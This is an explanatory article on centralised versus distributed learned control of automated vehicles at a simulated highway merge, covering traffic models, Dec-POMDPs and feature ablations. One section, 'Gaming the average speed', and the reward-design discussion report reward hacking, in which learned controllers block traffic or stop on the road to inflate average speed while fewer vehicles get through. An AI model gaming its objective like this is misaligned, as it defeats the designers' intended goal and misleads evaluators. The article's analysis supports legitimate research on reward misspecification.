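# Centralised and distributed control of autonomous vehicles: what shared information adds to local decisions

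## What a vehicle can know and who decides

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. It can rely only on its own sensors, or it can also use information from other vehicles, roadside equipment or a traffic control centre. In some designs, an outside computer chooses its speed. Engineers compare these arrangements largely for their effect on traffic, because a few vehicles that drive smoothly can reduce delays for everyone behind them. Many of the direct comparisons date from 2020 to 2022, and most are simulations. Work from 2025 and 2026 has added revised standards for cooperation between vehicles and closer study of how far a vehicle can rely on the information others send it.

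Suppose such a vehicle is in the main lane of a motorway, a few hundred metres before a busy on-ramp. Its radar and cameras measure the distance and speed of the nearest vehicle ahead and the nearest behind. These four numbers and the vehicle's own speed are the core input in the merge experiments in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (Cui, Macke and colleagues, 2021). A position fix and a map add the distance to the ramp. If the view is clear, the sensors may also detect the next car about to join.

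An automated vehicle's sensors often have an obstructed view. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve*, simulated a four-lane highway with 60 vehicles per kilometre and gave each automated vehicle all-round sensors with a range of 200 metres. The sensors located only about 71 per cent of the vehicles within 50 metres because other vehicles blocked their view.

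Messages from nearby vehicles could fill some of the gaps. *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (Todisco, Andreani and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest messages, which carry the sender's position, speed and heading. Manufacturers have sold more than two million cars in Europe with one of the radios designed for these messages. A newer type of message lists what the sender's sensors perceive, including pedestrians and cars that have no radio, and is sent between once and ten times a second. Later messages are planned to include the sender's intended manoeuvres, so that two vehicles can agree on who goes first.

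No single vehicle can observe how many vehicles are in the bottleneck, the average speed over the next three kilometres, or how much traffic is heading for the ramp. A road operator gets this information from detectors in the road surface and cameras above it. It is called system-level information because it summarises traffic over a stretch of road or a whole network.

### Two separate questions

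Every arrangement answers two questions: which computer chooses the vehicle's acceleration, and what information does that computer use?

| Arrangement | What chooses the acceleration | Information it uses | Example at the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only control | Each vehicle | Its own sensors and position fix | Eases off when its radar detects a car on the ramp |
| Distributed control with shared information | Each vehicle | The same, plus messages from vehicles or the roadside | Eases off earlier, after a message about a queue beyond the ramp |
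| Centralised control | One controller for all controlled vehicles | The observations of all controlled vehicles | Orders one vehicle to open a gap and another to close up |

A central controller does not necessarily have more information than cars that decide for themselves. In the study by Cui and colleagues, the central controller received only the five local numbers from each automated car, whereas some of the independently driving cars also had the average speed of traffic up to the junction. Comparing two such systems changes both where decisions are made and what information is available, so the result alone cannot separate the two effects.

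If every vehicle sent all its observations to every other, instantly and without error, each could work out the best plan for the whole group and carry out its own part, provided that all of them broke ties by the same rule. A central computer could do no better, so the choice between central and distributed control would depend on delay, cost, and what happens when a link or a computer fails.

Official terminology uses one scale for what a vehicle knows and who decides. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Cooperative Driving Automation Transportation Systems Management and Operations Strategies and Use Cases* reproduces four classes of cooperation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Class A is status sharing and class B is intent sharing, and both change only what a vehicle knows. In class C, vehicles seek agreement on a joint plan. In class D, "I will do as directed",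 someone else makes the decision. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a class D concept in which roadside infrastructure directs merging vehicles, and gives a procedure for testing it in simulation or on a test track. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) states that nothing in it implies that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. Local-only control is therefore the natural baseline, and sharing information has to improve on it enough to justify the expense.

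### Waves, queues and measures of traffic

A stop-and-go wave is a band of slow traffic that travels backwards along the road as drivers brake and accelerate in turn. One can start at a merge when a joining car forces the vehicle behind it to brake and each following driver brakes a little harder than the one ahead. A line of vehicles has string stability if such a disturbance does not grow as it passes from vehicle to vehicle. Waves can also start without a merge. In *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves*, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2024) describe a Japanese experiment with 22 cars on a single-lane ring, where driving behaviour alone caused waves. They report that waves usually travel against the traffic at 10 to 20 km/h.

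A message from further ahead could give a car more time to brake than its own sensors can. A car travelling at 100 km/h and a traffic wave moving towards it at 15 km/h approach each other at about 32 metres per second. Sensors with a 200-metre range therefore give about six seconds of warning at most, while braking gently from 100 km/h to a standstill, at 1.5 m/s², takes about 18 seconds. A message about a wave two kilometres away gives about a minute of warning.

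Once a queue has formed at a bottleneck, the road often carries less traffic than it did just before, an effect called the capacity drop. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects*, cite losses of 3 to 18 per cent across different sites, and of 5 to 18 per cent at a single merge at different times. They attribute the loss mainly to some drivers briefly hesitating when the vehicle ahead speeds up, which opens an unused gap in front of them. In drone footage from Nanjing, two such drivers were about 3.5 and 4.2 seconds late. At 2,000 vehicles an hour, a car passes every 1.8 seconds, so such a delay can waste the space of two cars.

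Studies disagree on whether a road's capacity drops once a queue forms. *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* (2021) puts the published range at 2 to 25 per cent, but also reports a study by Anderson and Davis, who compared capacity before and after queues formed at three Californian bottlenecks over several hundred days and found no drop. If the drop is real, a controller that prevents the queue lets more vehicles through. Otherwise there is little lost capacity to recover, though smoother driving may still save fuel and reduce stress.

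Most of the experiments involve mixed traffic, where human-driven and automated vehicles share the road. The penetration rate, the share of vehicles that are automated and controlled, is often around 10 per cent. The rate also affects how much information is shared, because a vehicle without a radio sends nothing. If 10 per cent of vehicles are automated and placed at random, the vehicle ahead of an automated one is human-driven nine times in ten. Todisco and colleagues note that messages about the sender alone depend heavily on the penetration rate. Messages about perceived objects depend on it less, because one equipped car can report a dozen others.

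Outflow, the number of vehicles that leave the studied road per hour, is one measure of success. Average speed is another, but a learning controller can raise it while letting fewer vehicles through. Cui and colleagues rewarded their automated cars for average speed on a simulated merge, and speed rose from 7.3 m/s with human drivers to 19.3 m/s, while outflow fell from 1,558 to 1,379 vehicles an hour. The cars held back the vehicles behind them, which kept others from entering the simulated road, and vehicles that have not entered are not counted in the average. Zhang, Macke and colleagues (2021) point out that a congested road and a free-flowing one can have the same outflow, and they report both measures.

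### Simulated roads and simulated drivers

Much of this research runs on SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source program that simulates each vehicle individually in short time steps. *Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) describes a widely used layer on top of SUMO that connects it to a library of learning algorithms and lets researchers assemble experiments from modules. One module, the observer, sets what information a controller receives about the simulated world, such as only the nearest vehicles or also the length of a queue. Researchers can vary this information without changing the road or the drivers.

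Formulas represent the human drivers. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model of Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. The model computes a driver's acceleration from the driver's own speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead, and the closing speed $\Delta v$, which is positive when the gap is shrinking.

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

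The first two terms in the bracket describe driving on a free road, where the driver accelerates at up to $a$ and eases off near the desired speed $v_0$. The last term represents braking and grows when the actual gap $s$ falls below the desired gap $s^*$. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance $s_0$, a time gap $T$ multiplied by speed, and an allowance for approaching the vehicle ahead, scaled by the comfortable deceleration $b$. Wu and colleagues list typical values of $v_0$ = 30 m/s, $T$ = 1 s, $a$ = 1 m/s², $b$ = 1.5 m/s², $\delta$ = 4 and $s_0$ = 2 m.

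With these values, a driver travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind a vehicle at the same speed, has a desired gap of 22 metres and accelerates gently, at 0.26 m/s². If the vehicle ahead is 5 m/s slower, the desired gap rises to 63 metres and the driver brakes at 3.6 m/s², the kind of late, sharp reaction that strengthens a traffic wave.

Two features of the Intelligent Driver Model limit what the simulations can show. Its drivers respond only to the vehicle ahead, although a real driver may see brake lights much further on. Its inventors also designed it to be free of collisions, so a study that uses it can show a good deal about flow but very little about safety. The choice of model matters too. According to SUMO's documentation, the default is the Krauss model, in which maximum braking is a hard limit, while in the Intelligent Driver Model it is a looser one.

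### The merge as a formal problem

Researchers often write such tasks as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP: several decision-makers, none of which observes the whole situation, act to increase a common reward. Zhang and colleagues set out the merge as a tuple $(S, \{A_i\}, P, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, T, \gamma)$. For car $i$ on its way to the ramp, the parts are these:

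- $S$ is the set of states. One state holds the position and speed of every vehicle on the road, including those that car $i$ cannot see.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to car $i$, here its possible accelerations. One acceleration for each controlled car makes a joint action.
- $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action. Nobody writes it out; the simulator does its work by moving the traffic forward one step.
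- $R$ is the reward for the whole group, such as the number of vehicles that leave the road in that step.
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations that car $i$ can receive: its speed, the gaps and speeds ahead and behind, its distance to the merge, and the speed and position of the next car on the ramp.
- $O$ gives the probability of each observation, given the new state and the joint action just taken. Blocked views, sensor noise and lost messages enter here.
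- $T$ is the number of time steps, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one.

A policy is the rule that turns a car's observations into an acceleration, or into a probability for each possible acceleration. Each number in the policy's input is called a feature.

This notation separates what a vehicle can know from who decides. Shared information changes $\Omega_i$ and $O$, so each car still chooses its own action but observes more first. Centralised control merges the cars into a single decision-maker that receives all the observations and chooses the joint action, which reduces the Dec-POMDP to an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process. Zhang and colleagues assume that a car learns about the next vehicle on the ramp either from its own cameras and radar or from infrastructure that computes the information and sends it, which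 leaves open whether the car relies on shared information. The policy is the same in both cases, but the first is local-only control and the second needs a transmitter at every ramp.

Most of these studies use reinforcement learning, a systematic form of trial and error, to find a good policy. A neural network starts by choosing accelerations more or less at random. The simulator runs an episode, which in Cui and colleagues' study lasts 2,000 steps of half a second each, and records the rewards. The algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to make actions followed by high reward more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. The reward may use system-level information that no car has while driving, such as the average speed of all vehicles. Zhang and colleagues needed about seven hours on a desktop processor to train one policy, and tested each policy in 100 simulated runs. Training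 produces a policy that does well in the training traffic, but does not prove that it is the best possible.

### Why more information should help, and why it sometimes hurts

For a perfect decision-maker, extra information can never do harm. Let $y$ be what the car observes by itself, $z$ an additional message and $u$ the acceleration it chooses. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_u \mathbb{E}[R \mid u, y, z]\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_u \mathbb{E}[R \mid u, y]\Big].$$

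On the left, the car picks its best action after receiving the message $z$, while on the right it picks without $z$. A car that has $z$ can ignore it and follow any rule that uses $y$ alone, so the best rule on the left is at least as good as the best on the right. The same reasoning applies to many steps and many cars, as long as all the cars pursue the same reward.

Suppose a car is about to join from the ramp half of the time. A vehicle on the main road gains 6 points by slowing early if a car is there and loses 2 if the ramp is empty; holding speed scores 0. Without a message, its best rule is always to slow, which averages 2 points. With a reliable message, it slows only when a car is there and averages 3. If the message were pure noise, the best rule would be to ignore it and always slow, which would still average 2.

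A learned policy has no such guarantee, because it has to learn which features to ignore. Each additional feature adds parameters to fit from the same number of episodes, and chance patterns that the policy can mistake for real ones. The typical values of some features also change during training. When Cui and colleagues gave their cars the average speed up to the junction, learning became less stable. They suspect this was because the feature mostly indicated congestion early in training, but mostly indicated free flow once the policy had improved.

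Errors in the messages are another source of harm. Mohammadisarab and colleagues simulated a highway on which half of the vehicles broadcast everything they detected. With perfect data, the share of vehicles that a car could locate to within five metres at short range rose from 71 to about 98 per cent. With noisy sensors, it rose from 50 to about 75 per cent. But when several senders reported the same vehicle, their noisy reports often failed to match, and the software registered several vehicles instead of one. Errors in the senders' satellite positions added an average of one such ghost vehicle even with precise sensors, and noisy sensors raised the average to four. A car that brakes for a ghost could start the wave that the messages were meant to prevent. This does not contradict the theorem, because an ideal controller would know the error rates and discount the reports accordingly, whereas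 the simulated cars used a fixed rule that grouped nearby detections.

The argument also leaves out the limited capacity of a shared radio channel. Todisco and colleagues describe congested roads where many vehicles perceive nearly the same objects and all report them, which loads the channel with duplicates. An early 2026 draft from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, would have senders prioritise the objects most worth knowing about, so that a vehicle reports a pedestrian stepping into the road before it reports a parked car.

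### The arithmetic of central control

If each car has $k$ possible accelerations, $N$ cars have $k^N$ joint actions. With three options per car (brake, hold, accelerate), 5 cars have $3^5 = 243$ joint actions and 30 cars have $3^{30}$, about $2 \times 10^{14}$. A computer that checked a billion joint actions per second would need more than two days to make one decision, but cars in traffic need a new decision every half second. A car that decides for itself has only its own three options to check, regardless of how many other cars there are.

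This count overstates the difficulty in one respect, because a neural network does not check joint actions one by one. The central network of Cui and colleagues takes in five numbers per car and puts out one acceleration per car, so going from 5 cars to 30 increases its input only from 25 numbers to 150. The number of possible combinations still matters in training, when the network has to find good ones by trial and error. Training is also hard, according to Cui and colleagues, because the reward covers every vehicle on the road, most of which the controller hardly affects, and because an action near the ramp changes the outflow only much later. Their central controller for up to 30 cars, tested on a model of Interstate 696 in Michigan, did worse than simulated human drivers. That road was also more than ten times as long as the one on which central control of 5 cars had worked, so the failure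 cannot be attributed to the number of cars alone.

Distributed control is also hard in theory. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proved that finding the best joint policy for two or more decision-makers with separate observations is NEXP-complete. No algorithm can solve every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. For one decision-maker with partial observations, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which most theorists think is hard but less so. Distributed control is harder because each car must choose well without knowing what the others have observed, and therefore without knowing what they are about to do.

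The two results do not conflict. Bernstein and colleagues hold the number of decision-makers fixed and measure difficulty against a problem description that already lists every joint action, and that list grows exponentially as cars join. In practice, nobody computes the optimum for either kind of control on a busy road. Researchers who choose distributed control usually train a single policy, install a copy in every automated car, and accept the performance it achieves. Piccoli (2023), in *Control of multi-agent systems*, adds that a central controller may not be able to reach every agent in a large system. He concludes that good controls should act on few agents and use as little information as possible.

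## A highway merge: one central controller against independent vehicles

In 2021 Cui and colleagues trained a central controller and a group of independent cars on the same simulated merge, and the two did almost equally well. The road comes from a set of test problems that *Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic* (Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2018) introduced so that researchers could compare their methods.

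### The road and the two controllers

The main road runs for 600 metres before a 200-metre ramp joins it, and ends 100 metres later. The target inflow is 2,000 vehicles an hour on the main road and 200 on the ramp. Evenly spaced automated vehicles make up a tenth of the main-road traffic, while the ramp carries only human drivers. The human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model with a time gap of one second. Neither road has priority, so when two vehicles reach the junction together, the slower one yields.

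Cui and colleagues cite a real capacity of 2,250 vehicles an hour for one lane, which should be just enough for the total demand of 2,200. But with only human drivers, stop-and-go waves form at the merge, and only 1,558 vehicles an hour leave the road.

The central controller is a neural network that takes in the five core numbers (own speed, plus the gaps and speeds ahead and behind) from each of at most five automated cars. It lists the cars in order of entry, fills empty places with zeros, and outputs an acceleration for every car. Pooling the observations provides some information about conditions further along, since the speed of the first automated car reflects how congested the road is ahead of the second. But the network receives no positions and no information about the ramp, so it cannot directly distinguish a car 50 metres from the merge from one 500 metres away.

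The independent cars all run copies of a single network. Each copy takes in its own car's features and outputs one acceleration, so the number of cars can vary. To make up for the missing overview, Cui and colleagues added three numbers to the original five features: the car's distance to the merge, the speed of the next vehicle on the ramp, and that vehicle's distance from the junction. The shared network is trained on every car's experience.

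The researchers trained both kinds of controller with Proximal Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. For each design, they trained three policies, kept the one with the highest reward, and tested it in 100 simulated runs with different arrival times. The table gives the means with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Controller | Trained to maximise | Outflow (vehicles/h) | Inflow (vehicles/h) | Average speed (m/s) |
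|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | – | 1,558 ± 3 | 1,725 ± 3 | 7.3 |
| Central | Outflow | 1,804 ± 7 | 1,865 ± 7 | 16.2 |
| Central | Closeness to a desired speed, with a penalty for small gaps | 1,725 ± 7 | 1,769 ± 7 | 19.0 |
| Central | Average speed | 1,379 ± 3 | 1,408 ± 3 | 19.3 |
| Distributed, best version | A mix of own travel time and average speed | 1,797 ± 7 | 1,857 ± 7 | 16.0 |

Compared with human drivers, the best central controller raised outflow by 15.8 per cent and the best distributed policy raised it by 15.3 per cent. Cui and colleagues report that the difference, about 7 vehicles an hour, is not statistically significant. Taken at face value, their intervals put the central controller's advantage between −2 and +17 vehicles an hour, or at most about 1 per cent.

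*Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2022) suggests how so few cars can have so large an effect. Automated cars trained for a highway ramp, among other roads, learned to hold traffic back upstream so that vehicles at the merge did not need to slow down. The effect resembles ramp metering, in which a traffic light on the ramp spaces out the joining cars. Each automated car used only information about its surroundings, which supports the finding that cars can do much at a merge with local observations, although Yan and colleagues also assumed ideal communication between vehicles in the background.

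### Gaming the average speed

Holding traffic back can also make a controller look better than it is. Researchers before Cui and colleagues, including Vinitsky and colleagues, judged such controllers by average speed:

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t} v_{i,t}$$

Here $v_{i,t}$ is the speed of vehicle $i$ at time step $t$, $n_t$ is the number of vehicles on the road at that step, and $T$ is the number of steps. Because $n_t$ excludes vehicles still waiting to enter, blocking the entrance raises the average by emptying the road.

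If each run starts with no traffic, inflow minus outflow gives the number of vehicles on the road when the run ends after 1,000 seconds. This is about 46 with human drivers, 17 with the central controller trained on outflow, and only 8 with the one trained on average speed. Of the roughly 610 vehicles due to enter in that time, about 130 were left waiting outside with human drivers, 90 with the outflow controller, and 220 with the controller trained on average speed. The 19.3 m/s average for that last controller covers only the vehicles that got onto the road.

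A controller cannot raise outflow this way, because a car that cannot enter cannot leave either. But outflow counts all vehicles alike, so a controller could in principle raise it by making the 200 vehicles an hour on the ramp wait for the 2,000 on the main road. Cui and colleagues mention minimising the longest delay of any vehicle as an alternative goal that would prevent this, but they did not train for it. They also report inflow only for the two roads combined, so it is unclear whether part of the gain came from delaying ramp traffic.

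Machine-learning researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, meaning that a policy scores well on its reward but does badly at the task its designers intended. The merge has become a standard example. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), larger neural networks, which can represent more elaborate policies, learned this behaviour at a merge in the same simulator, and mean speed rose while journeys took longer. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a version in which the automated car stops permanently on the ramp, so traffic on the main road speeds past and the cars behind it never arrive. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still uses the merge to test defences, and defines the true goal as short commutes and gentle acceleration.

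*Z-Merge* (2025), which gives vehicles traffic information from a roadside unit, still measures efficiency by average speed. However, its reward penalises queues on the main road before the merge and in the acceleration lane, which discourages vehicles from blocking either.

### Selfish and collective rewards

The central controller could train directly on outflow, but the independent cars could not. In training, a car collects rewards only while it is on the simulated road, and its effect on outflow appears after it has left. Cui and colleagues therefore gave car $i$ this reward at each time step:

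$$r_{i,t} = \begin{cases} -\eta_1 + \eta_2\, s_t & \text{while the car is on the road} \\ B & \text{when it leaves} \end{cases}$$

The first, selfish term is a fixed penalty $\eta_1$ for every step the car spends on the road. The second, collective term rewards the car for $s_t$, the average speed of all vehicles as a fraction of the maximum speed, with weight $\eta_2$. The two weights add up to 1, and $B$ is a bonus of either 0 or 20 points for leaving.

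| Selfish weight $\eta_1$ | Collective weight $\eta_2$ | Exit bonus $B$ | Outflow (vehicles/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,750 ± 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 1,772 ± 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1,622 ± 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 20 | 1,791 ± 7 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 20 | 1,797 ± 7 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 20 | 1,741 ± 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 1,750 ± 7 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 1,745 ± 7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 271 ± 6 |

With a purely collective reward and no bonus, outflow fell to 271 vehicles an hour, 17 per cent of the figure for human drivers, and average speed fell to 1.5 m/s. An automated car would stop on the main road and let the merging vehicles pass at full speed.

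The reason is fairly clear from the formula, which gives a car points for a step on the road whenever $s_t > \eta_1/\eta_2$. With $\eta_1 = 0$, this holds whenever anything is moving. Suppose that early in training traffic moves at a quarter of the maximum speed. A car that leaves after 100 steps collects 25 points, and a car that stays for 400 steps collects 100. Cui and colleagues conclude that learning became trapped in a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve even though much better ones exist. When $\eta_1$ is at least as large as $\eta_2$, staying on the road longer can never earn points, because $s_t$ cannot exceed 1.

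The exit bonus made the collective reward effective, raising outflow from 271 to 1,745, but why it worked is slightly puzzling. The distributed training used a discount factor of 0.998, so delaying a 20-point bonus by one step reduces its value by 0.04 points. A car earns more than that from another step on the road whenever traffic moves at over 4 per cent of the maximum speed. In theory, the cars should still have stayed on the road and taken the bonus later. The bonus probably worked by steering the early stages of learning, when a car that happened to leave received a large and obvious reward.

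Even with a purely selfish reward and no bonus, the cars raised outflow by 12 per cent over human drivers. A car that avoids a full stop at the merge saves time for itself and the cars behind it, so individual and collective interests overlap a good deal on a single-lane road. When the selfish reward included a bonus, adding a collective weight of 0.1 or 0.2 raised outflow by another 19 to 25 vehicles an hour.

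The cars need the system-level information in that small collective term only during training, and researchers have since built on this division between training and driving. In *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026) study a merging bottleneck and argue that cars cooperating on local observations alone can improve overall traffic only to a limited extent. During training, a central network with a view of all the traffic estimates how well things are going and guides the cars' policies. Each car then chooses its own actions. Its policy handles other automated cars and human drivers separately, using the previous decisions of the automated cars but only the past movements of the human drivers. Liu and colleagues report better traffic efficiency than with rule-based control or standard learned policies.

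### A road ten times as long

Cui and colleagues next tried central control on their model of Interstate 696, which they reduced to one lane and one ramp. The main road runs 3.1 kilometres before the merge and 5.1 kilometres after it, with the same demand as on the short road. With human drivers, the outflow was 937 ± 6 vehicles an hour. This is much lower than on the short road, largely because a car takes about eight minutes to reach the end, half the length of a run.

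A central controller for up to 30 cars, trained on outflow over the whole road, reached 367 ± 2. It let in only 562 vehicles an hour, about a quarter of the demand. The few vehicles on the road averaged 19.6 m/s, the highest speed for any controller on this road, so ranking by average speed would have put the worst controller first. The same design trained on the reward of Vinitsky and colleagues reached 638 ± 11, still well short of human drivers.

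The long wait between an action and its reward may have done more harm than the number of cars. The central controller used a discount factor of 0.99 per half-second step. At the speed of human traffic, a car that passes the merge on Interstate 696 leaves the road about 620 steps later. Since $0.99^{620}$ is about 0.002, the reward for a good decision at the merge kept only about 0.2 per cent of its weight in training. On the short road, where the exit is 100 metres past the merge, the wait is about 12 steps and the reward keeps 89 per cent of its weight. A discount factor closer to 1 might have helped the 30-car controller considerably, though it would also have made the learning signal noisier.

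The researchers found an approach that worked when they limited control to a window around the merge, with road segments about as long as those of the short road. Inside the window they ran the five-car controller from the short road without further training, and outside it the automated cars drove like human drivers. Outflow rose to 1,017 ± 10, 8.6 per cent above the figure for human drivers. A controller trained from scratch inside the window reached 1,013 ± 9, which was not significantly different, but reusing the old one cut training time by up to 80 per cent. The choice of reward mattered here too. With the reward of Vinitsky and colleagues, both versions ended slightly below human drivers.

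A window of this kind is still central control, but only of a single ramp. One computer beside the road would need a radio link to a handful of cars over several hundred metres, much as in SAE's class D concept for merging. Central control of a whole motorway is a much larger task. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, describes central control during driving as impractical in many real settings because it demands too much communication, synchronisation and computing, and because the whole system stops working if the controller fails. Such control is still largely confined to simulations and tightly controlled applications.

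Cui and colleagues did not test the independent cars on Interstate 696, so their case that distributed control scales better rests on the fixed size of each car's input and output. The follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction* (2021), studied only distributed control. Its policies improved on human traffic with as few as 1 per cent of vehicles automated, but did worse in conditions unlike those they were trained in. On a road with two ramps, cars approaching the first could not detect congestion at the second.

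### How comparable the two policies are

The experiment is too loose to conclude from the near-tie on the short road that it makes no difference whether a central controller or the individual vehicles decide. The intervals cover differences between 100 test runs of one trained policy, such as when each vehicle arrives, but not differences between training runs, because Cui and colleagues trained each design three times and tested only the policy from the best run. They also say that performance varied widely during training and that the distributed policies did not always reach the published results.

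One row of the reward table gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and no bonus, each step on the road lowers a car's reward by at least 0.8 points, which gives it a strong incentive to leave. Purely selfish cars have nearly the same incentive, but their outflow was 1,750 vehicles an hour, compared with 1,622 here. Luck in training is a likely explanation, and it would mean that results can vary by more than 100 vehicles an hour. Even much smaller variation would obscure a gap of 7. If results from repeated training of the same design had a standard deviation of 30 vehicles an hour, the best of three runs would on average beat a typical run by about 25, and the best runs of two equally good designs would often differ by 20 or 30.

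The two approaches also received different amounts of tuning and training. Cui and colleagues tried nine reward settings for the independent cars and three for the central controller, and the headline figures come from the best setting for each. The independent cars trained on 15,000 simulated runs and the central controller on 10,000. The independent cars also had a higher discount factor, so they gave more weight to distant consequences.

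The information differed too, probably by more than the description of the policies suggests. The distributed policy with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a bonus has exactly the same outflow, inflow and speed as one that Cui and colleagues list elsewhere as having every feature they tried. They were presumably the same policy, and the slightly better one with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 very likely had the same inputs. Those inputs include the average speed of all traffic between the car and the junction, which no car can measure by itself. The best distributed result therefore probably did not come from local control alone, although the paper presents its distributed policy as free of communication. With only the five core numbers, the independent cars reached just 1,611.

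The central controller also had very little to coordinate. There were about 17 vehicles on the road at the end of a run, and fewer than one in ten were automated, so it usually controlled only one or two cars. Two cars hundreds of metres apart, with human drivers between them, can do little together that they could not do separately. A fairer test would give both controllers the same features and reward, put enough automated cars on the road for them to get in each other's way, and report every training run.

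## The same merge: which extra features helped

To find out what the independent cars needed to know, Cui and colleagues ran a second experiment on the short merge road. Every car had the five core numbers about itself and the vehicles ahead and behind. The researchers then added up to three kinds of information and trained new policies for each combination, always with the same reward (weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and a bonus of 20 for leaving the road). The additions were:

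- the car's distance to the junction, which a position fix and a map provide;
- merging-car data, meaning the speed of the next vehicle on the ramp and its distance from the junction;
- the average speed of all vehicles between the car and the junction.

| Added to the five core numbers | Outflow (vehicles/h) | Inflow (vehicles/h) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,611 ± 11 | 1,658 | 16.0 |
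| Merging-car data | 1,601 ± 9 | 1,657 | 15.0 |
| Distance | 1,663 ± 11 | 1,726 | 14.6 |
| Distance and merging-car data | 1,675 ± 10 | 1,742 | 14.4 |
| Average speed and merging-car data | 1,667 ± 15 | 1,726 | 14.9 |
| Average speed and distance | 1,686 ± 6 | 1,756 | 13.5 |
| All three | 1,791 ± 7 | 1,851 | 15.9 |
| Human drivers, for comparison | 1,558 ± 3 | 1,725 | 7.3 |

Cui and colleagues published no result for the average speed on its own.

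Adding distance alone raised outflow by 53 vehicles an hour, while adding merging-car data alone lowered it by 10. Chance variation in training can shift a result by much more than 10, so the four rows between 1,663 and 1,686 are best treated as tied, as are the two near 1,600 with each other, and only the full set is clearly ahead.

With only the five core numbers, fewer vehicles got onto the road than with human drivers. The speed results alone would not have shown this, because traffic was slightly faster than with the full set.

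The reward was also a poor guide to outflow, which matters because Cui and colleagues kept the training run with the highest reward out of three for each combination. Cars given average speed and distance earned the lowest total reward of the seven combinations, 426 points, but had the second-highest outflow. Cars given no extra features earned the second-highest reward, 458 points, and had nearly the lowest outflow. A likely reason is that the reward penalises time on the simulated road but not time spent waiting to enter it. Choosing each run by its outflow might have changed the order of the middle rows.

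### Dividing the credit

The full set of features raised outflow by 180 vehicles an hour compared with the core numbers alone. Distance and merging-car data together accounted for 64 of these. The other 116, almost two-thirds of the gain, came only when the average speed was added.

The gain of 116 can't all be credited to the average speed, because each of the three features seems to add more than 100 vehicles an hour when it comes last. Adding distance last gains 125, and adding merging-car data last gains 105. The three last steps add up to 346, nearly twice the total gain.

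The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, removes this dependence on order. It averages what a feature adds over every order in which the features could arrive. If $F$ is the set of added features and $V(S)$ is the gain in outflow from a subset $S$, the share of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[V(S\cup\{j\})-V(S)\big].$$

An exact calculation needs a result for every combination of features, or $2^L$ results for $L$ features. *Explainable AI-aided Feature Selection and Model Reduction for DRL-based V2X Resource Allocation* (2025), a study of how vehicles share radio channels, approximates the values because retraining for each combination would take too much computation. Three features make only eight combinations, and Cui and colleagues tested seven of them.

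Let $x$ be the missing result, the gain from the average speed alone. The shares are $84 - x/6$ vehicles an hour for distance, $54 + x/3$ for the average speed and $43 - x/6$ for merging-car data. The average speed would have the largest share only if $x$ exceeded 61, which is more than the gain from distance alone. So there is at least as good a case for crediting the improvement to distance, which needs no messages, as to the average speed. The shares are subject to all the chance variation in training that affects the table, so they are better evidence of how much the features' effects depend on one another than of how much each feature contributes.

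### Why the features work better together

Cui and colleagues do not explain why the full set did so much better than any pair. One plausible reason is that a car needs all three to work out whether it will reach the junction at the same time as the merging vehicle. If the car is $d$ metres from the junction and traffic ahead of it averages $\bar v$, and the ramp vehicle is $d_r$ metres away at speed $v_r$, the arrival times are roughly

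$$t_{\text{car}} = \frac{d}{\bar v}, \qquad t_{\text{ramp}} = \frac{d_r}{v_r}.$$

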